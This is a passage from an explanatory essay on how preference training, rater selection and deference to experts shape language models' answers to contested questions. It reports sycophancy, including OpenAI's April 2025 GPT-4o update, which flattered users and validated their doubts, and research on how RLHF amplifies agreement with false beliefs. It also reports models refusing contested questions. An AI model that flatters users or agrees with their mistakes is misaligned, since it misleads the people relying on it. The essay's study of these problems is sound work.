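On a contested question, a lower count is more likely to mean that the model has stopped giving a position that informed people hold. The counts by task from Jain and colleagues suggest that some models vary their answers on the wrong tasks. These are the average counts for five answers from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, first with ordinary sampling and then with a prompt that asks for the kind of variety suited to the task.

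| Task | What counts as different | Ordinary sampling | Prompt suited to the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual question with one answer | The answer | 2.55 | 1.06 |
| Mathematics problem | Method of solution | 1.13 | 1.62 |
| Question about history or society | Factual perspective | 1.22 | 2.96 |
| Creative writing | Plot, tone, genre and similar elements | 1.87 | 4.22 |
| Advice or opinion | Viewpoint | 1.40 | 4.00 |

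With ordinary sampling, the model gave more distinct answers per factual question than distinct viewpoints per opinion question, even though at most one of the factual answers can be right. The factual questions were deliberately hard, and a model that does not know an answer may guess differently each time. The prompt for the factual questions included an instruction to keep the answer the same, so the fall to 1.06 distinct answers reflects consistency rather than accuracy.

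Raising Gemini's sampling temperature from 1 to 2, which makes unlikely words more likely, increased the number of viewpoints only from 1.40 to 1.61, whereas the prompt increased it to 4.00. The model could therefore express views that it rarely expressed without the prompt. For these requests, much of the narrowness was in the model's default answers, which it gives when nobody specifies a perspective. These defaults still matter in practice because the prompt produced all five answers in a single reply, while five people who each ask for advice in the ordinary way will mostly get the same viewpoint.

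### When a prompt no longer works

Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) point out in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* that most studies of narrowing, including *Artificial Hivemind* and *Where Does Output Diversity Collapse in Post-Training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026), test only a model's default answers. Dierking and colleagues call a model steerable if it can faithfully take a perspective when instructed to. A model can lean heavily to one side by default and remain fully steerable, which would make the lean easy to correct. Their experiments tested whether training toward one perspective also damages steerability.

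The researchers used 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers that reflect opposite cultural values. One is whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary flexible. The questions cover six pairs of values, such as individualism and collectivism. For each pair, the researchers trained one copy of a model toward each side, using 1,417 of the questions. They tested the copies on the rest, which included questions about work and family, two subjects left out of the training.

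Trained by imitation, GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 all learned to choose the favoured side on nearly all the test questions within a small fraction of the first pass through the data. As training went on, they also stopped following instructions to take the other side. A steering instruction might be to prioritise personal autonomy even if the model would otherwise recommend something else. A question counted as steerable only if the model followed instructions for both sides. By the end of training, almost no questions were steerable for Llama. When steering failed, the models chose the favoured side regardless of the instruction.

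With both DPO on GPT-4.1 mini and RLHF on Llama, a weaker KL penalty led to a greater loss of steerability after the same number of steps. In both cases, this loss also spread to subjects absent from the training and to free-text answers, though it appeared later there. Some models that no longer picked the opposing option could still argue for it in free text, until further training weakened that ability too.

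The models could have lost the ability to identify the answer that fitted the instruction, or they could have identified it and still given the trained answer. To find out which, Dierking and colleagues described one side's values and asked the models which of two options expressed them. Performance on this test fell at nearly the same rate as steerability, and steering rarely worked on questions where the models failed it. Less often, a model identified the right option but still did not choose it when steered.

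The loss was reversible. After brief training on recognition questions alone, Llama's recognition and steerability both rose from near zero to over 90% on the test questions, while its default changed little. Because it recovered so quickly, the original training had probably hidden the other perspective rather than erased it. However, the recognition questions were worded much like the steering instructions, so part of the recovery may come from practice on a closely related task.

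These experiments used a far more one-sided signal than ordinary post-training does. In the main runs, every label favoured the same side, which the researchers chose. They say the set-up does not represent deployed models, whose training combines many objectives. Such a signal could come from experts who unanimously endorsed one position, a crowd with a shared prejudice, or a company's written guidelines. Evidence from released models is less controlled. Dierking and colleagues cite Sorensen and colleagues, who found instruction-tuned models less steerable than their base models across a broad range of tasks.

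### Training for a chosen mix of positions

Restoring steerability leaves the default untouched. To change the default, Dierking and colleagues propose that developers specify how often each perspective should appear and penalise the policy for departing from that mix. In theory, the best policy then compromises between the ordinary result of training and the target:

odds = (odds after ordinary training)^(1 − α) × (target odds)^α

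Here α runs from 0 to 1 and increases with the strength of the penalty. In the drug-policy example, ordinary training with a KL weight of 0.1 turned a 60/40 split into odds of 58 to 1. If the target is an even mix, the odds fall to 7.6 to 1 when α is 0.5. When α is 0.9, they fall to 1.5 to 1, which matches the raters' original split. The penalty changes how often each position appears, but not the relative frequency of different answers within a position, such as a clear argument and a muddled one.

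The practical version is less exact. A language model rates the position of each answer, and the penalty applies to the ratings pooled over all prompts that involve the same pair of values. Dierking and colleagues consider this a more natural goal than making a model vary its position each time someone repeats a question. But a model could reach an even mix by always favouring one side on half the questions and the other side on the rest, and a user who repeated a question would get the same position each time. In preliminary tests on one 8-billion-parameter model, the method moved the mix of positions on one pair of values closer to the target, but the model learned a one-sided preference on another pair.

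Developers who use this method must also choose a target, and opinion surveys are one possible source. In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) trained a small model to match how survey respondents' answers divide.

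## Training toward expert, public or divided opinion on contested questions

Developers could train a model toward the results of an opinion survey, the positions of professional bodies, principles chosen by members of the public, or a fair account of the disagreement. A direct test would train otherwise identical models toward each target and compare the accuracy and range of their answers to unsettled questions. No published experiment seems to do this for the positions of professional bodies, although the literature is large and a search could miss one. The closest studies either compared other targets or examined only reward models, so their evidence is indirect.

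### How disagreement disappears before training

For the 2025 NVIDIA dataset, Wang and colleagues again kept only the three ratings of each answer pair that were closest to one another. If those three differed by more than two points on the −3 to 3 scale, the researchers dropped the pair, reasoning that the task was too subjective or that raters had overlooked something.

The rule's effect on a contested question depends on how many people rated it. Suppose every rater gives either −2 or 2 to a pair of answers on drug policy. If five raters split three to two, the rule keeps only the three matching verdicts, so the pair looks unanimous. If three raters split two to one, the rule drops the pair because the verdicts are four points apart. Milder verdicts of −1, −1 and 1 are close enough to keep, but their average rounds to zero, and the researchers left such ties out of reward-model training.

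If 60% of the rater population favours decriminalisation and everyone holds such firm views, the filter removes 72% of the pairs with three raters, and the result favours decriminalisation in 77% of the rest. With five raters it keeps every pair, and the result favours decriminalisation in 68% of them, the same as with a simple majority vote. In both cases the remaining verdicts are unanimous. This filtering makes sense for an integral, where disagreement usually means somebody made a mistake.

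Minority answers can also disappear after training. *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale* (2026) describes a method that samples several answers, groups them by meaning and returns one from the largest group. On a contested question, this returns the most common view among the samples without showing the user that there were others. The method changed little in the paper's tests because the model's samples were already so similar.

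### What raters disagree about

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined the individual raters' judgments behind two datasets, HelpSteer2 and MultiPref. They counted a pair of answers as diverging if raters preferred different answers and at least one rater had more than a slight preference. This was true of 24% of pairs in HelpSteer2 and 39% in MultiPref. The researchers then read samples of these pairs to find the causes of disagreement, and a single pair could have several.

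| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the answer | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Request open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, for instance in poetry | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Expert raters might resolve many of the disagreements over errors. They have no special authority on length or taste, and when the disagreement is over how technical an answer should be, they might choose one that suits other experts better than it suits the person asking. Most of the prompts were ordinary requests, such as whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, so these percentages are weak evidence about why people disagree over drug policy.

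The researchers also tested whether reward models' scores reflect such disagreement. If they do, the gap between two responses' scores should be smaller when raters are divided. The gaps in their conventional reward models separated diverging pairs from agreed ones no better than chance, scoring 0.44 to 0.49 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Training on every individual vote instead of the majority verdict made almost no difference. This is evidence against the odds rule's assumption that score gaps reflect how raters split, at least on pairs the reward model has not seen. Training a policy with such a reward model would push it about as hard toward one side of a dispute as toward an answer everyone prefers.

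Language models did no better as judges. One named a winner in 73.1% of the MultiPref pairs on which raters agreed and in 73.8% of those on which they disagreed. Zhang, Wang and colleagues had more success with reward models that predict a range of scores for each answer. These models picked the preferred answer about as accurately as before, and the best of them was better at detecting disagreement, with a score of 0.65. A developer who used it to identify disputed questions would still misclassify many.

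Preserving every split would also be a mistake, because some raters have no opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues cite a 1964 study by Philip Converse, who found that people asked the same political question months apart often gave practically unrelated answers. If half the raters choose at random, an observed 60/40 split means that the raters who hold a view are split 70/30. Other raters may agree about the issue but interpret the instructions differently, with some taking "helpful" to mean informative and others taking it to mean comforting. Asking the question again in different words would reveal the random answers, but not the different interpretations of "helpful".

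### Truthfulness data and political lean

A reward model can favor left-leaning statements even when it is trained only on statements that are plainly true or false. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) trained reward models of three sizes, from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained each size separately on four collections of correct and incorrect statements: science questions, claims about Wikipedia topics, TruthfulQA, and simple facts and falsehoods written by language models. The reward models then scored 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements on the same topics. In 11 of the 12 combinations of size and collection, the left-leaning statements scored higher on average, and the lean was usually stronger in larger models.

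Political material in the training data is an unlikely explanation, because the researchers found very little of it (about 2% of TruthfulQA and less than 1% of the other collections) and removed it before training. Style could also play a part. If false statements and right-leaning ones both used "not" more often, for example, a reward model might learn to give lower scores to statements containing "not". To check, the researchers trained a much simpler model that used only short runs of words. It showed a similar lean when trained on the machine-written facts, so style may account for that result, but its lean did not match the reward models' on the other three collections.

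The lean has several possible explanations. GPT-3.5 wrote the political statements and may have worded the left-leaning ones more like textbook facts. The reward models may also have learned to associate factual language with one political side from their pretraining text. The researchers did not train the same models for any other purpose for comparison, so the lean may have little to do with truth.

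The results by topic do not fit the idea that the models simply learned facts that favour one side's policies. In the researchers' regression, left-leaning statements scored 0.23 points higher on labour unions but only 0.07 higher on climate change, where scientific evidence is more directly relevant. On the death penalty, right-leaning statements scored 0.15 higher. Gaps like these could matter in training, because with a KL weight of 0.1, a gap of 0.23 turns even odds into about 10 to 1. But Fulay and colleagues did not train a policy model, and people rarely ask a model to choose between two slogans. Their experiment also used answer keys, not the judgements of experts or official bodies. It gives a reason to check any model trained on facts for political lean, but it does not show that deferring to experts causes one.

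### Principles chosen by the public

Constitutional AI is a training method in which a language model, instead of a person, compares two answers using a constitution, a list of written principles such as "choose the response that is most respectful". In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) let the public write a constitution. They recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population in age, gender, income and region, leaving out people who had never heard of generative AI. Participants voted on statements about how a chatbot should behave and could add their own.

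Software sorted the voters into two groups so that people within each group had similar opinions. Each statement's score was the share of the first group who agreed with it multiplied by the share of the second. The researchers kept statements that scored at least about 0.723, which takes just over 85% support in each group if support is equal. A statement with 95% support in one group and 60% in the other scores only 0.57, although 78% of all voters would support it if the groups were equal in size.

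*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is a kind of majority rule. The formula partly answers this objection, because the larger group cannot impose a principle that the smaller one rejects. But a minority too small to form its own group can still lose every vote. The high threshold also removes principles on which the public is divided, so this method trains toward public consensus.

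The researchers trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's standard one, which draws partly on the United Nations' Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Everything else was the same, including the training data, the number of steps and the random seeds. Using the public constitution did not lower the model's mathematics score. The public model solved 85.6% of GSM8K's school mathematics problems and the standard model 85.2%, a difference of about five problems. On a test of general knowledge, they scored 72.3% and 72.4%, respectively.

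The public model relied less on stereotypes in all nine categories of a bias test, which included age, disability and religion. The test asks questions that the given information leaves open, such as which of two people is bad with computers. Declining to guess is then the right response, so the public constitution's emphasis on impartiality may explain part of the improvement. People who chatted with both models found no clear difference in helpfulness. The standard model scored 22 Elo points higher on harmlessness, equivalent to winning about 53% of comparisons, and this was barely significant. (The paper's table labels the same score "harmfulness", which would reverse its meaning.)

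The two models handled contested subjects differently. Asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained why the scientific consensus is that it was real, while the standard model refused to answer. On political opinion questions, the public model seems to have declined more often, and its answers matched the views of every American political group two to three percentage points less well than the standard model's did. A constitution written by ordinary people therefore seems to have made the model defer more to evidence on factual questions and say less on questions of value. But the moon-landing example comes from prompts that the researchers wrote to bring out differences, and they did not measure the range of either model's answers. The standard constitution was also not a statement of expert consensus, so the comparison cannot show what training toward expert consensus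 would do.

### When every candidate answer takes the same side

Changing the raters achieves little if they never see the answer they would prefer. A rater who writes "I'm struggling with a loss" might want a reply that affirms their faith. If the model offers four secular replies, the rater can only pick the best of those, and the data won't record a preference for a religious one.

In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, using everyday requests and answers chosen to express different values. One scale ran from traditional to secular values, and the other from security to self-expression. People in every country varied widely on both. Answers in English from 21 language models clustered at the secular and self-expressive ends, in a region that contained only 41%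 of people's scores. On average, 15% of sets of four sampled answers included a traditional one.

The researchers then tried to teach models each of the four values using prompting, imitation, DPO and GRPO. All four methods worked poorly with ordinary candidate answers, even those in PRISM, a dataset whose answers came from 21 models. They worked much better when a single model wrote the candidates together after being told to produce "four responses that represent diverse values". That instruction also raised to 60% the share of candidate sets that contained a traditional answer. GPT-4o did the scoring, and it agreed with the researchers' own labels in 80% to 91% of cases.

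They used this approach to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons from the same five countries. At least ten people judged each of more than 2,500 sets of answers, enough to reveal a split that three raters could easily miss. The dataset records differences in values among the public, but it does not compare the public with subject specialists.

### Covering the range of views, or matching their shares

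When a dataset records disagreement, the developer still has to decide what the model should do with it. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, distinguish three aims, using the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. Under Overton pluralism, the answer covers the range of views people reasonably hold, such as broad expansion, expansion with exemptions and no change. The second aim is steerability, which Dierking and colleagues tested. Under distributional pluralism, the model gives each answer as often as people in a chosen population do, for instance 50%, 30% and 20% of the time.

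OvertonBench, a benchmark by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, measures coverage. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes its 60 questions, each with opinions that people wrote in their own words. The benchmark groups people with similar opinions and checks how many of the groups an answer represents. An answer can sound neutral and still leave out a group. According to *Coordinates of Capability* (2026), Poole-Dayan and colleagues found that coverage scores were moderately negatively correlated with political neutrality, perhaps because centrist answers leave out views on both sides.

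Coverage of different views is hard to score fairly. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning* trained models to present several views and changed the benchmark's grading prompt to suit such answers. Under the new prompt, the grader checks whether an answer contains at least one perspective that matches the person's view, instead of whether the whole answer matches it. This avoids penalising an answer for including other people's views, but it could also give full credit to a list of slogans.

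Pairwise calibrated rewards, the sets of reward models described earlier, instead aim to match the share of raters who prefer each answer. Halpern and colleagues trained sets of up to eight on four datasets, one of which used simulated votes. They measured error as the squared difference between the share of reward models and the share of raters preferring an answer. A single reward model that always picks the majority side of a 60/40 split has an error of 0.4², or 0.16. Two to four reward models were enough to get a lower error than any single model of this kind could. A Bradley–Terry model that predicted a 60% chance would also match the split, but training with a small KL weight would then exaggerate the majority's share. The researchers did not train the separate policies that their method calls for. They caution that on highly contested issues a neutral answer, or occasionally a refusal,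 is often safer than mirroring the population.

A model can match the overall split of opinion and still misrepresent the groups within it. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, option A is preferred by 80% of one group and 20% of another group of equal size. A model that reverses the two groups' views still matches the overall 50/50 split. If the groups were specialists and the public, the model would attribute each group's opinions to the other.

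### One question, three answers

Some questions combine a settled fact with a disputed value. One is whether schools should require the measles vaccine. The evidence that the vaccine works and does not cause autism is very strong. How far a government may override parents' wishes to protect other children is a matter of values. An answer trained toward the position of a national paediatric association might read:

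> Yes. Two doses prevent about 97% of measles cases, serious side effects are rare, and large studies have found no link with autism. Schools should therefore require the vaccine and exempt only children who cannot have it for medical reasons.

An even-handed answer would keep the facts and open up the second part:

> The vaccine is safe and very effective, and it does not cause autism. Whether schools should require it is a separate question. Supporters say that children who cannot be vaccinated depend on others for protection. Opponents say that parents should make medical decisions for their children, even when most doctors would choose differently. Some people favour a requirement with exemptions for parents who object on grounds of conscience.

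An answer that reports the distribution of views would add how common each position is. The survey figures here are invented:

> The vaccine is safe and very effective, and specialists overwhelmingly agree that it does not cause autism. People are more divided about requiring it. In a national survey this year, 60% of adults supported a requirement with medical exemptions only, 25% wanted exemptions for conscience as well, and 15% opposed any requirement. Among paediatricians, the figures were 85%, 10% and 5%.

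The first answer skips a step at "therefore", since someone could accept every fact in it and still oppose the requirement. The second answer states that step, but a reader could conclude that the three positions are equally common. The third corrects this, but its figures will go out of date, and a policy's popularity is not evidence that it is right. The third approach is also useful only if survey results guide how the model presents opinions, not facts. If 20% of adults believed that the vaccine caused autism, a model that matched opinion on every question would make that claim in one answer out of five.

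A coverage benchmark can have the same fault if it counts every cluster of opinions. Wu and Bodhwani describe the target as views that people have established as relevant or defensible, so someone still has to decide which views qualify. The raters could also divide the work, as Coyne recommends. Paediatricians would check the claims about the vaccine, and people who hold each position would judge whether the answer states it fairly.

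### Whether to defer to consensus

The main reason to defer to the institutional consensus is accuracy. Suppose that the consensus is right on 95 of 100 factual yes-or-no questions, and that a model can spot four of the five mistakes but also wrongly rejects 10% of the correct positions. On average, it would fix four errors and introduce 9.5, lowering its accuracy from 95% to 89.5%. Departing from the consensus improves accuracy only if more than half of the departures are correct. The argument is weaker where there is little evidence and the consensus is less often right, and it does not apply to the part of a question that depends on values.

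Deference can also protect people from harmful popular mistakes, such as the belief that antibiotics cure colds. Some models already seem to hold to the consensus under pressure. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) tested three openly available models on three subjects with a scientific consensus, and they did not shift to false balance when users expressed doubt. Critics of deference can reply that safe advice must also be usable, and that official bodies may know less than users about what users can do, as the abuse survivors' answers suggested. This is a good reason to consult users about whether advice is feasible, but not about factual questions such as whether antibiotics kill viruses.

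The most familiar objection is that official positions change. In 2000 the American Academy of Pediatrics advised parents of high-risk children to withhold peanuts until age three. It dropped the advice in 2008, and a trial published in 2015 found that eating peanuts early greatly reduced the risk of allergy. A model trained on the old advice would have repeated it until someone retrained it or gave it access to newer guidance. Defenders of deference can reply that popular opinion was no better a guide and that medical research corrected the mistake. Their reply is most convincing if the model's answers also show how strong the evidence is. The 2000 advice rested on little evidence, and an answer that made this clear would have been less misleading.

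Training on specialist material does not guarantee that a model will be candid about its uncertainty. *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (2026) found that models trained further on scientific text were no more factual than general ones. They used more confident language, although their internal probabilities indicated less certainty. The paper suggests that they had learned the assertive style of scientific writing without its rigour. Raters who reward an authoritative tone could have a similar effect, although the models in this study were not trained further on preferences.

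Critics also object that official recommendations contain value judgements. The paediatric association weighs parental choice against the risk to other children, so a model that deferred to it on the whole question would present the association's values as findings. One reply is that people often want a recommendation, and a model that never gave one would be of little use to a parent with an appointment tomorrow. The model can meet both concerns by giving the recommendation and naming the value behind it, for example "if protecting classmates matters most to you".

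Minority positions may be harder to protect. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) argues that preference training pulls a model's hypotheses toward what raters already believe. Using scientists as raters might make this worse, because they have read much of the literature the model learned from. The paper does not test this argument with scientist raters. Someone who favours deference could answer that a model can give the consensus by default and still develop an unorthodox hypothesis on request. That works only if the model remains steerable after training.

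Deference can also make experts appear to share responsibility for decisions that the company still controls. Coyne warns that a company may claim to follow independent experts while it selects them, instructs them and overrules them when it disagrees.

Even if people agreed that experts should settle questions of fact and the public should settle questions of value, they would still disagree about which questions are factual and which are about values. Coyne gives the example of whether a model should say who won the 2020 American presidential election or decline to answer. The result is a fact, but he would still want a representative group of the public to decide whether the model may refuse, because a refusal raises questions of democratic legitimacy.

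## Evidence from deployed systems and developers' choice of raters

Developers decide whose judgements to follow whenever they update a product, and a few have published accounts of the results. These cases involve much larger models and far more feedback than most published experiments. But developers usually change several things between releases, and outsiders know only what the company chooses to report.

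### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The most detailed account is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), about an update to GPT-4o, then widely used in ChatGPT. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good judgement. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used fresher data and memory (the details ChatGPT keeps about a user).

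Offline tests, which use fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. The users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of the company's own expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but none explicitly reported sycophancy, and no pre-release test measured it. OpenAI released the update because of the users' positive reactions.

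OpenAI began rolling out the new version on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI had decided to change the model's system prompt, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The testers were experienced model designers who knew the Model Spec, OpenAI's written rules for how its models should behave, rather than subject specialists such as physicians judging medical answers. In Coyne's terms, they served as an extension of the designers. The case therefore suggests that trained staff can notice a problem that users' ratings do not reveal, but it provides no evidence about subject specialists. The evidence about staff is also limited, because OpenAI does not report how often testers had similar doubts about updates that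 turned out well.

### Which causes OpenAI names

OpenAI's first explanation, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Its later, more cautious account gave an "early assessment" that the changes to the model had each looked beneficial alone but may together have caused the sycophancy. OpenAI believed that the changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. User feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers, so the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data had probably amplified the shift. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

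A new signal could have this effect even if the old one has no fault. Suppose, as a made-up example, that the primary signal scores an honest answer 0.4 points above a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer 0.6 points higher. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight and the thumbs signal 20%, the honest answer leads by 0.20 points. If each has half the weight, the flattering answer leads by 0.10. With a KL weight of 0.1 and even starting odds, the ideal policy favours the honest answer by 7.4 to 1 under the first weighting and the flattering answer by 2.7 to 1 under the second.

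OpenAI did not publish the actual weights or a version of the model trained without the thumbs signal, so although that signal plausibly contributed to the sycophancy, how much it contributed is still conjecture. Only OpenAI could settle this, by repeating the training and leaving out one change at a time.

### How training can amplify agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain when training on preferences makes a model agree more often with a user's false belief. They divide the possible answers into those that agree with the belief and those that correct it. For the ideal policy, their result amounts to

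odds of agreeing after training = odds before × (average of e^(r/β) over agreeing answers) / (average of e^(r/β) over correcting answers)

where r is an answer's reward and β is the KL weight. (The paper uses β for the inverse of this weight.) Agreement becomes more common if the first average is larger than the second. With a large KL weight this nearly always means that agreeing answers have the higher average reward. With a small one, a few very high scores can dominate the average.

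For example, suppose a model agrees with a false belief 30% of the time. Every correcting answer scores 0, while 90% of the agreeing answers score −0.2 and the other 10%, perhaps the most charming ones, score 0.5. Agreeing answers score lower on average, and training with a KL weight of 1 reduces agreement to 28%. With a KL weight of 0.1, however, agreement rises to 87%. A developer who checked only the average rewards would have expected agreement to fall. A model that almost never agrees with the belief before training is largely protected, because training multiplies odds that are close to zero.

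The rewards depend on the raters. Their preferences can be measured on pairs in which one answer agrees with the user and the other corrects them. If the Bradley–Terry formula describes the raters' choices, agreeing answers get the higher average reward when the log odds of preferring agreement, averaged over these pairs, are above zero. Strong preferences count for more than mild ones. If raters prefer agreement by 60 to 40 on nine pairs out of ten but reject it by 99 to 1 on the tenth, the average is slightly below zero and the reward favours correction. Specialists would probably give more of these firm rejections in their own field, but Shapira and colleagues did not compare kinds of rater.

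They did measure how often existing reward models score agreement with a user's mistake above a correction. They took factual questions and added a user's mistaken belief, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure", or had the user challenge the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The answers that endorsed the mistake scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of prompts.

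These scores predicted behaviour when the researchers sampled several answers per prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As they sampled more answers, agreement became more common on prompts where it scored higher and less common on the others. This method selects answers without changing the model, so the result is only indirect evidence about training. In a separate comparison, a model agreed with users' mistakes more often after PPO training than before it.

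The paper offers two reasons why raters might prefer agreement. An agreeable answer can seem kinder, even to a rater who knows the user's belief is false, or the rater may share the misconception. If the second reason is important, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer, as ChatGPT users do with a thumbs-up. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that raters who did not write the prompts would produce less sycophantic models, but they have not tested this. If they are right, expert raters could help partly because they are not the users, and general raters judging other people's prompts would provide that part of the benefit too.

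They also derive the smallest correction that stops training from increasing agreement: subtracting a fixed amount from the reward of each agreeing answer. In the example with the KL weight of 0.1, the amount is 0.27 points. The developer needs a reliable way to detect agreement and must know that the user's belief is false. That is possible for a mistaken sum, but the penalty can't be used to decide whether a model should agree with someone's view of drug policy.

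### Public votes and expert-level prompts on Arena

Arena, the website formerly called Chatbot Arena, offers another comparison between the public and people with specialist questions. Visitors vote on answers to their own prompts, so here too the rater wrote the prompt. In November 2025 the site added a leaderboard, Arena Expert, for the hardest prompts from expert users. LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* compares 139 models' style-adjusted scores on the general and expert leaderboards, using data from 1 December 2025. The figures below are the differences between each model's expert and general scores.

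| Model | Change from general to expert score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +85 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking version | +57 |
| Grok 4 | +22 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +9 |
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | −18 |
| Grok 4.1 | −25 |
| GPT-4o versions | −29 to −39 |
| Gemma models | −33 to −70 |

Some pairs of models ranked in a different order on expert prompts than on general ones. Grok 4.1 led Opus 4.5 by 1465 to 1460 on general prompts, practically a tie, but Opus led by 1545 to 1440 on expert prompts, enough to win about 65% of comparisons. Most changes in score were much smaller. The median was +15 for thinking models, which reason at length before answering, and −9 for the rest. LMArena reports changes in score rather than rank. It gives no margins of error, so the most extreme changes among the 139 models may be partly due to chance.

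LMArena attributes the wider gaps to experts' higher standards. The gaps may instead arise because difficult prompts reveal differences in ability that easy ones do not. Two good models may write equally pleasant birthday messages, but only one may be able to find the error in a statistical analysis. The voters and the prompts changed together, and LMArena does not explain in its analysis how it identifies expert users. A clearer test would be to have ordinary visitors vote on the answers to expert prompts too, and compare their votes with the experts'. The visitors might not notice the error in the statistical analysis, for example, much as readers in experiments by Wen and colleagues approved wrong answers when they had only a few minutes.

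Developers can also train a model specifically to win public votes. In April 2025 Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena, which later described it as "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Mark Zuckerberg said in an interview, also quoted by Willison, that the public version had no such tuning and ranked lower. The two versions may have differed in other ways too, but Meta evidently thought the version tuned to win votes was not quite the one it wanted to release.

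### xAI's move from generalists to specialists

In September 2025 xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, laid off at least 500 of the roughly 1,500 people who labelled its training data, according to Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk’s Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees* (2025). Reuters' *xAI Lays Off Hundreds of Generalist AI Tutors* (2025) reports that the company told staff it was reducing its team of generalist "AI tutors". xAI announced on X that specialist tutors were "adding huge value" and that it would immediately make that team ten times larger, with people from science, finance, medicine and other fields.

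The hiring continued into 2026. In March, xAI was advertising for bankers, traders and credit analysts to teach Grok subjects such as distressed investing, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Hiring Credit Experts, Bankers to Teach Grok Finance* (2026). In June it paused recruitment of specialists. Bloomberg's sources said that the pause was temporary and that the human resources department could not keep up with the applicants, according to Bhowmik's *Elon Musk’s xAI Reportedly Pauses Hiring For Grok ‘AI Tutors’* (2026). A few days later the team still included hundreds of experts, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* (2026).

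Grok 4 came out before the layoffs and gained 22 points on Arena's expert prompts relative to its general score, while Grok 4.1 came out about two months after them and lost 25. This difference does not show that specialists made Grok worse, because much of Grok 4.1's training data may date from before the change in raters, and xAI could have altered the training method, the other data and the intended personality in the same period. The measure also falls when a model becomes more popular with general visitors and its expert score stays the same.

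### What experts earn, and what they do for it

Much of this work goes through companies that recruit experts for AI developers. One of the largest, Mercor, hired over 30,000 contractors in 2025 and has had OpenAI and Anthropic as clients, according to Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*. Slashdot's *A New White-Collar Gig Economy*, citing Bloomberg, reported that Mercor was paying experts more than $1.5 million a day in November 2025. Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI* later put the figure at more than $4 million a day. In November 2026 Mercor raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion. Its chief executive, Foody (2026), argues in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that demand for specialised knowledge grows as models become more capable, though Mercor has a financial interest in investors believing this.

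Mercor puts its average pay at $111 an hour, compared with $31 for the average AI trainer, according to Dagens PS. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that advertisements offered civil rights attorneys $400 an hour, some physicists $170 and software engineers up to $120. These advertisements may describe a few scarce roles, so they are a poor guide to typical earnings.

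If one expert label is as informative as about seven general ones, as in the earlier example, an expert at $111 would be a bargain compared with the average trainer at $31, provided they work at the same speed. A $400 attorney costs 13 times as much as the average trainer, but when errors are random, even a perfect rater is worth only about 11 raters who are right 65% of the time. Paying that much for simple comparisons would make sense only if attorneys avoided mistakes that general raters share, or if general raters were right less than 65% of the time.

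Many experts write problems for models instead of choosing between two answers. At Mercor, according to Dagens PS, they write clinical cases, legal questions and mathematics problems hard enough to make a model fail, then correct its answer. Developers can use a problem with a reliable answer key to score thousands of attempts, so it may be worth much more than one comparison. They also use such problems to test models, which improves training only indirectly. Developers could therefore pay experts well even if expert preferences add little.

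Developers' spending shows what they expect to be useful. It is also some evidence that they are right, because they can run private experiments and might stop buying data that made no difference. But they also spend money for commercial reasons. According to Bhowmik, xAI recruited bankers as part of an effort to make Grok more useful for financial work, and a company may follow its competitors without testing whether they are right. Training two otherwise identical models on the same budget, one with specialists' judgements and one with general raters' judgements, would show whether specialists help more. The developers that hire specialists have not published this comparison. Developers also still seek feedback from the public. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI called user feedback critical to its decisions and planned an extra round of testing with volunteers before some releases.

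### Written policies on facts and disputed values

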